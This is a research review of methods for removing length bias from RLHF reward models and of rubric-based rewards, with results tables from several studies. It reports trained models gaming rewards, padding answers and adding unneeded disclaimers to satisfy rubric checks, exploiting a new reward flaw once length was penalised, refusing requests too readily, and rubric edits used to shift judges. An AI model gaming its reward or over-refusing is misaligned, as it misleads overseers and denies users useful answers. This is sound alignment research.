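ODIN, the 2024 method that Bu and colleagues used for comparison, gives each answer two scores, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the length score to follow the answer's length and the quality score to be unrelated to it, while the two together have to predict the raters' choices. Only the quality score is then used to train the policy. Shen and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, using a small second model to capture the preference for length. In one of their tests, people preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

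ODIN's quality score had almost no correlation with length and predicted raters' choices nearly as well as before. At any given answer length, policies trained on it scored better than ordinary ones. Other teams have had mixed results. In Bu and colleagues' version, the policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter. In another team's test, a policy trained with ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. The ODIN policy also did worse than the model before RLHF, so the training itself may have failed.

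### Pairs that differ in only one respect

Two answers in a preference dataset usually differ in both content and length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) creates artificial pairs that differ in only one of the two.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B. The researchers write several versions of A that keep its meaning but match B's length, for example by cutting filler and repeated sentences. They also write longer versions of B. A classifier checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the reward model reverses its preference in more than half of the new comparisons, the researchers conclude that it preferred A for its length, and they add a training pair that ranks B above the shortened A. They also remove or replace details in an answer without changing its length, and train the reward model to prefer the original.

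According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and made answers shorter. That is the largest gain reported for any of these methods, but it comes from one model with about three billion parameters, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty.

The relabelling step is also questionable, because it relies on the reward model's change of preference and nobody asks a person to compare the shortened A with B. If the shortening made A harder to follow, the reward model might prefer B for that reason, and Kim and colleagues would still count the change as length bias.

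### Fitting the curve

A fixed cost per token assumes that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao and colleagues found that this isn't so. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias.
2. They train a small second network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. Since it has no other information, it learns the curve that relates length to reward.
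3. They train the reward model further, to predict the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The two networks take turns training, so the curve keeps up with changes in the reward model.

The reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that cancelled the bias in a 50-token answer would therefore be far too large for a 300-token answer.

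The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight answers. In the other, it relabeled 8,000 preference pairs for training with direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with Qwen2.5-7B's answers before either step, and the win rates are corrected for length.

| Reward model | Win rate, best of eight | Average tokens | Win rate, DPO | Average tokens |
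|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 148 | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 125 | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM also came first with another model, Gemma2-9B, where it raised the DPO win rate from 57.4% to 59.5%.

FiMi-RM predicted the raters' choices about as accurately overall as the ordinary reward model for Qwen (69.8% against 70.1%). It was more accurate when raters had chosen the shorter answer (65.7% against 56.9%) and less accurate when they had chosen the longer one (73.6% against 80.7%). Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. That may be partly right, but some of those longer answers were presumably better, and the researchers acknowledge that people often prefer more detail.

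### Removing length from a finished reward model

In March 2026, Fein and colleagues published a correction that needs no retraining. They gave each of their five reward models pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one padded, and recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each answer. The difference between the average state for padded answers and the average for concise ones is a direction, an arrow pointing from concise towards verbose. For every new answer, they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along this arrow before the model turns the state into a score:

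edited state = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the hidden state and p is the arrow, scaled to a length of 1. In principle the edit works whether the model penalises or rewards longer answers, because in both cases the score can no longer depend on the arrow's direction.

The table shows how often each model in the padding test described earlier preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, before and after the edit.

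| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

Three models clearly improved on padded answers, and the small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 37 points, but it had little mathematical ability to begin with. With padding, the correct answer was the longer one, so DeBERTa's preference for longer answers had raised its score.

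The edit did little harm to general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test, the five models' average fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Reward models also have to pick good answers from many candidates, and for two of the models, the test on fixed pairs of answers was a poor guide to how well they would do this. When DeBERTa chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the edit raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%, despite its collapse on the padded pairs. AllenAI-Llama-8B had gained the most on those pairs, but on general requests, the answers it chose after a similar edit won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the ones it had chosen before. For the other four models, the figure was between 51.5% and 54.4%.

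### Shorter answers, worse facts

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed cost per token and then checked what else had changed. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers, and an algorithm called GRPO made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward was

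penalised reward = reward model's score − cost × (number of tokens / 100)

The length penalty was 0, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 8, an answer that was 100 tokens longer had to score 8 points higher to make up for the penalty. The researchers trained four copies of the model at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

They then asked each model 1,000 open trivia questions and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. A Claude model graded the answers. They also asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the length of their answers to general requests.

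| Measure | Before training | Cost 0 | Cost 4 | Cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall. But with the largest penalty, the models got far more of the open-ended questions wrong and were slightly more confident in their answers. Training without a penalty had no such effect, so RLHF alone was not the cause.

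Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training stops exploiting one flaw in the reward and starts exploiting another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already gets lower scores from reward models. In the March study, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer made Skywork-Llama-8B choose it over a wrong one 27 percentage points less often. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models write more when they are uncertain also fits this explanation.

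However, less hedging doesn't explain why the models answered fewer questions correctly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave the new answers higher scores when they were more confident, or whether the models refused to answer more often.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at the highest length penalty runs from 29% to 52%, which suggests the four copies differed widely. The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

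The experiment had little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. The middle penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with changes in accuracy and confidence small enough to be due to chance. The clear damage came with the highest penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against shortening answers below their original length than against undoing the growth that RLHF causes.

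Lamparth and colleagues' test of a fixed penalty on three larger models provides similar but weaker evidence. The win rate still fell late in training, and they noticed that the models had become too ready to refuse requests. They did not measure refusals in a model trained without the penalty.

### Why a test on fixed answers can miss this

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. If the scores no longer correlate with length and are still higher for better answers, the correction seems to have worked. But training makes the policy write new answers, and when these get shorter, they may also change in other ways.

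Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a basic limit of such tests. In a simplified form of their example, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and real quality, and a correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the fixed collection, so the test always shows that the correction has removed the reward for length and left the rest intact.

Now suppose that developers use this corrected reward to train four different starting models. According to the formula for the best possible policy, removing the reward for length also lowers any feature that tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers, and raises any feature that tends to accompany brevity. The outcome therefore depends on what that model's longer answers are like:

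| Longer answers from the starting model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | None | Rises |
| Worse and more confident | Falls | Rises |
| Slightly better and more confident | Falls | Falls |
| Better | None | Falls |

The test result is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer in the collection. Adding more answers or features to the collection doesn't help tell the cases apart, because the missing information is about the starting model. In the trivia experiment, the link between length and confidence was apparently reversed, with shorter answers sounding more certain.

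In practice, length correlates with other features of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore favour telling people they were right. In the trivia experiment, though, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the models abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

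The proof has an exception when the fixed answers come from the starting model itself, because researchers can then reweight them to predict the effect of training. These predictions become unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting model would rarely have written.

Fixed tests can still be informative. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the accuracy of ten reward models on a standard test correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with how well they worked in use. That is high enough to help in choosing a reward model, but not high enough to show that a particular correction has done no harm.

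### What would a better test look like?

A better test is to apply the reward with and without the correction to the same starting model and compare the new answers. Researchers can do this with a short training run or by having the reward model pick the best of many answers. They need to measure both real quality and features the correction was not meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting model.

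Researchers tested a published correction that estimates the curve relating reward to length and subtracts it from the scores. Across prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for several models the correlation changed from positive to negative.

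When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers, the results got slightly worse for two of the five models, slightly better for two and stayed about the same for one. The win rates were all within two points of 50%, so this is weak evidence of harm. The paper that introduced the correction reported gains of 7 to 9.5 points after preference training, and Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the correction's strength for each model.

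Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without another taking its place. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from tests that Lamparth's team ran. Twelve, including ODIN, FiMi-RM and Kim and colleagues' method, reported better answers but did not measure enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

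This doesn't mean that the 30 methods failed. The survey applies a standard that it proposes itself, and Fein and Lamparth, who worked on the survey, also worked on the March method, which is one of the five with a recorded failure. The standard is also strict, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, even an improvement, as a sign that the bias has moved. A penalty that also made a model less overconfident would not count as a clean success. Even a method that passes has been shown to be safe only for the features that researchers measured.

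### What a length penalty leaves undefined

A length penalty lowers the reward for every added token, regardless of whether it is useful. Which content is worth keeping still depends on the reward model, which learned what "helpful" means from the same loosely defined comparisons as before. If the reward model scores something the reader needs too low, training with the penalty may remove that content first.

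Suppose that in the Lagos and Berlin example, the reward model gives 0.5 points to a 20-token sentence about calendar apps and 0.1 points to a 10-token remark that Berlin moves an hour ahead in late March. A penalty of 0.02 points per token reduces the first score to 0.1 and the second to −0.1. Training would then favor a shorter answer that keeps the unrequested sentence about apps and drops the remark about March, even though the remark is more useful to someone arranging a weekly call until June.

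A length penalty would also give a model less reason to cover every interpretation of a vague request. Whether the model then asked for clarification or guessed would depend on how the reward model scored questions and wrong guesses, which the penalty would not change.

None of these studies compared vague requests with precise ones, so they don't show whether a length penalty would reduce the extra length that vague requests sometimes cause. A good first test would use the twelve models from the trivia experiment, which differ in how much their training penalised length.

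## Do detailed rubrics stop answers from growing?

A rubric replaces one overall judgment of helpfulness with a list of separate checks, which makes the standard more precise but doesn't always make answers shorter. Training with a rubric cut the average answer length almost in half in one experiment and nearly tripled it in another. Much of the difference probably comes from what the checks reward, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

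### Splitting "helpful" into parts

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to break helpfulness into parts. The researchers, who worked at Nvidia, worried that models trained on ordinary preference data would learn to favor length, so they had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail), as well as overall helpfulness.

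The helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with correctness (0.85), less strongly with coherence (0.63), and only weakly with verbosity (0.26), so more detailed answers tended to get only slightly higher helpfulness ratings. The answers averaged only about 500 characters, and many prompts asked for a summary or rewrite of a supplied text, so the result may not hold for long answers to open questions.

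Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B to write answers that match a requested set of ratings. A developer can ask such a model for high correctness and low verbosity, but by default they requested the maximum rating for all five attributes, including verbosity. Rating length separately let them control it, but they still had to decide how long an answer should be.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

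More recent methods turn the list of checks directly into a training reward. Each prompt has a rubric, and each item in the rubric has a weight w. A judge, also called a verifier, reads the answer and decides whether each item holds (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

reward = [Σ w·g (desirable items) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (undesirable items)] / Σ |w| (all items)

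Desirable items have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. An answer earns the weight of every desirable property it has and every fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Presence-based items reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based items reward it for avoiding a fault. The balance between them can decide whether a short answer wins. Suppose a rubric for the question about the time difference between Lagos and Berlin in January gives every item a weight of 1.

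| Rubric item | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| States that there is no difference in January | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that Berlin moves an hour ahead in late March | No | Yes |
| Explains the rules for changing the clocks | No | Yes |
| Suggests an app that converts between time zones | No | Yes |
| Adds nothing the user did not request | Yes | No |
| Reward | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

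The padded answer gets twice the reward, even though the rubric includes an item against padding. If that item is weighted w instead of 1, the short answer scores (1 + w)/(4 + w) and the padded one scores 4/(4 + w). The short answer scores higher only if w is greater than 3, the number of extra presence-based items the padded answer satisfies. A longer list of desirable content would need an even heavier item against padding.

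An answer can also fail a yes-or-no item only once. After the padded answer has mentioned calendar apps, it can add advice on small talk in meetings without losing more points. Deducting points for each unrequested passage would avoid this.

The choice of presence-based items matters too. If the writer deletes the items on clock rules and apps and leaves the others at a weight of 1, the two answers tie at 2/3. The items in the original rubric are all fairly specific, but the rubric still favored the padded answer because some of them rewarded content the user didn't need.

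### Rubrics that kept answers short

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable result in *Health-SCORE*. They started from HealthBench, a medical test in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and condensed those rubrics into 29 general items. During training, a language model chose the items relevant to each conversation, usually about 11 or 12, and a judge checked the answers against them.

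| Training reward | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 683 |
| Fixed general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' rubrics for each conversation | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

The shorter answers also scored higher on the physicians' own rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 on them when trained with Health-SCORE, and 0.278 when trained with only the criterion that a helpful assistant should follow the user's instructions.

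In one example, a user gave brief details of a child's ear infection and asked for them in the standard layout of a clinical note. The original model added possible examination findings that nobody had reported, as well as advice on painkillers and when to seek urgent care. The trained model only arranged the facts it was given. Much of what it left out was scope expansion, and the invented findings could have misled another doctor.

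One of the 29 items penalizes answers that are long, redundant or too detailed. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without it, so they can't show how much it shortened answers. Other items may have helped, such as the ban on assuming clinical facts that the user hadn't reported. The physicians' rubrics also shortened answers considerably, and some of them must have penalized wordiness, because the researchers derived their item from them.

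This experiment comes close to testing whether a vague standard in training lengthens answers. The model trained on general criteria wrote 65% more than the one trained with Health-SCORE, but less than the original model. The two sets of criteria also differed in more than precision, since only the Health-SCORE set had an item that explicitly penalized length. A fairer test would give both sets the same item on length and vary the precision of the others.

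Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, offer more ambiguous evidence. They had a language model propose reasons why people preferred one answer to another, and refined each reason until a judge using it picked the answer people had preferred. From just 70 pairs of answers, they built a rubric of about 60 items in five groups. A judge then used the rubric to label training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B.

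The table compares the resulting model with versions trained on labels from other sources. The corrected scores are adjusted for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, and for length on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard win rate, before and after correction | AlpacaEval win rate, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' rubric | 54.2% → 57.0% | 42.8% → 42.2% |
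| Skywork reward model | 55.1% → 50.3% | 44.8% → 41.5% |
| Checklists from an earlier study | 54.6% → 48.4% | 36.2% → 37.1% |
| No further training | 51.3% → 42.8% | 33.5% → 36.2% |

Xie and colleagues credit the increase on Arena-Hard to criteria such as clarity and conciseness. If the model's wins had depended on long, heavily formatted answers, the correction for length and formatting should have lowered its score. But the same correction lowered the score of the model trained with checklists, so breaking quality into separate checks was not enough by itself to prevent that dependence.

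AlpacaEval doesn't show the same advantage. Its length correction slightly lowered the rubric model's score and raised most of the other models' scores. The other models' results also came from an earlier paper, so differences in how the two teams ran the tests could explain some of the contrast on Arena-Hard. And win rates alone don't show whether the answers became shorter.

### Does a judge with a rubric still reward length?

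In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, six versions of two models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. Longer answers to the same question usually got higher marks, with a median correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. At first sight, this seems to show a strong preference for length.

In a comparison between writers, however, Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned almost the same average mark, 0.875 out of 1 compared with 0.868. Luna's marks ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, while its answers stayed about the same length. The study's explanation is that an answer covering more of the required points tends to be both longer and better, and that the judges rewarded that coverage.

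That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. Sonnet's answers might have been a little weaker in substance and received slightly higher marks because of their length. The study also didn't compare the marks long and short answers get without a rubric, so it can't show that the rubric removed a bias.

It did test which part of the rubric the judges needed. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well made the judges agree with one another much less and raised their marks by an average of 0.074. An official answer gives a judge something definite to compare with, which a general rubric such as Soumik's does not. But many requests to a chat assistant have no official answer, and a padded reference answer could teach a model to pad.

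### A rubric that nearly tripled the length

Models that answer an examination have not been trained to satisfy its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding models for satisfying a rubric during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one in another. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results as a panel but were not used in training.

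With the stronger verifier, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
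| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the second group of judges "rubric-free", but these judges had detailed instructions. They had to score conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably made them harsher on the trained model than an ordinary reader would be. So the comparison is between a list of required content and a set of general qualities, and the judges who used the general qualities were better at catching the padding.

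The fall in relevance is some of the best evidence that training can make answers less focused. The trained model scored close to 4, which the judges' scale defines as "mostly on-topic with some drift or padding". Because that definition combines drift with padding, the score doesn't show how much of the added text was off topic. The judges were all language models. Medical and science experts had checked how well they applied individual rubric items, but that doesn't validate their overall preferences.

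### Loose checking and missing penalties

Some of the growth came from a verifier that gave credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of items newly credited to the model during training that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. Another was accepting an answer that mentioned the right general subject but never made the specific point. A verifier that makes these mistakes rewards answers that touch on many subjects without explaining them properly, much as the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favored many general claims over a few specific ones.

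Stricter checking reduced the growth but did not stop it. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Science answers became 2.4 times as long with the weak verifier and 1.6 times as long with the strong one. The strong verifier also cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both fields. The researchers ran each combination only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

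A likely explanation for the remaining growth is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Presence-based items, which reward including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based items, which reward avoiding a fault, carried only 8.6%. On average, an answer with every listed fault would lose 8.6% of the available reward, and it could make up that loss by satisfying another tenth of the presence-based weight.

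During training, the share of presence-based items that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can easily gain reward by adding a disclaimer to almost any medical answer, whether or not the user needs it.

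Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training. Longer answers satisfied more presence-based items (r = 0.53), but length had essentially no relationship with absence-based items. However, length and rubric scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers accept that their evidence is correlational. They would need to train models on rubrics with different mixes of presence-based and absence-based items to show that the presence-based items made answers longer.

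Answers that satisfied more presence-based items also contained more incorrect claims (r = 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims barely changed. The longer answers apparently contained more mistakes because they made more claims.

The trained medical model's answers also grew on HealthBench, but less, to 1.7 times their original length. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence-based items make up 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't use them for the overall ratings, so differences between the two sets of prompts are a more likely reason for the smaller effect.

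### When the model can't see the list

In this kind of training, the verifier has the rubric but the model usually receives only the user's question. When Mahmoud and colleagues also put the rubric in the model's prompt, the medical model scored 0.75 by the panel's strict standard before training, compared with 0.25 when it had only the question. It could therefore already satisfy most of the items if it knew what they were. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

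A model that can't see the rubric has to guess which items are on it. Adding a fact that seems relevant makes sense, because it might earn credit and will rarely lose any. The same is true when a vague request has several readings, so a precise but hidden rubric can have much the same effect on a model as an imprecise request. Yang and colleagues did put the selected criteria in the prompt during training, which may be another reason their model didn't need to write so much.

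Two clinical benchmarks show that a hidden rubric can favor longer answers even when nobody has trained a model on it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations and revised a weighted rubric for each, and a panel of three language models scored the replies.

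Longer replies to the same conversation scored higher (r = 0.43). Among three attempts by the same model, the longer ones also tended to score higher (r = 0.26). The relationship was strongest for items about compassionate engagement, at 0.40, and close to zero for items about avoiding harmful content and avoiding moralizing. So longer replies did better on items that required something and no worse on those that required restraint. But the median model already satisfied over 94% of the restraint items, which left little room for a correlation.

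Muse Spark 1.2, the highest-scoring model, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, while the median across all the models was 320. It dropped to seventh place when Rein and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. They think this adjustment may go too far, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. Someone in a crisis may well need that content, so padding was not necessarily why the model came first.

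*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tested this more directly by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores rose by 0.058 out of 1 for every extra 1,000 characters, even though a single safety-critical error reduced an answer's score to zero.

Asking for detail also changes what a model includes, so some of the increase may reflect useful medical content. Adjusting for length left the ranking of ten models unchanged on scenarios built from real laboratory reports and changed it only slightly on simpler ones. Length can therefore raise scores with little effect on which model ranks first. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so an advantage of this size could matter more there.

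### Which changes to a rubric would help?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting existing rubric items, adding items for specific faults, and updating the rubric during training, but they did not test any of these. Based on a rough check using their figures, reweighting alone would probably not be enough.

The trained model's weighted score was 14.9 percentage points higher than the original model's on presence-based items and 2.0 points lower on absence-based items. The original model would score higher overall only if the absence-based items had more than seven times the total weight of the presence-based ones. This is a rough guide, because training with the new weights would have produced different answers.

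The ratio is so high because the conciseness rating fell by almost three points on a seven-point scale, while answers met the absence-based items about as often as before. Many of these items check for a particular error, such as a made-up eligibility rule. Giving such an item more weight can't make it detect padding, so the rubric would need a separate item for unnecessary content.

Adding such an item is promising, since the rubric that shortened answers most had one. It would need testing, though, because a model might then exploit some other weakness in the reward, as may have happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a study in which models wrote wordy evaluations of their own answers that could fool the verifier. That study proposed rubric items to prevent this. The main argument for updating a rubric during training, instead of keeping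 the original, is that new faults can appear.

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found natural-sounding rubric edits that passed a standard benchmark check but shifted a judge's preferences on other data. Models trained on the judge's verdicts picked up the shift. The researchers deliberately searched for such edits, so their results don't show how often ordinary editing causes the problem.

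Leaving out irrelevant items may matter as much as adding penalties. When Yang and colleagues applied all 29 of their items to every conversation, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.345 to 0.051. One item requires a combination of treatments and another requires the layout of a clinical note, so in a conversation that needed neither, they would reward content the user hadn't requested. The comparison measured quality, not length, but it shows that a longer list of criteria can be much worse than a shorter one that fits the request.

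It therefore matters most whether the required content is necessary, whether unnecessary content loses more points than it can gain, and whether the verifier checks each item strictly. The number of items matters much less. But deciding what is unnecessary brings back some of the vagueness that a rubric was supposed to remove.

Suppose the item against unrequested content in the Lagos rubric has a weight of 4. The short answer then scores 0.625 and the padded one 0.5. An answer that adds only the remark about late March scores 0.75 if the judge counts the remark as part of the request, and 0.25 if it doesn't. The rubric's writer could settle this by listing the remark as allowed, but would first have to know whether the user's plans run into spring.
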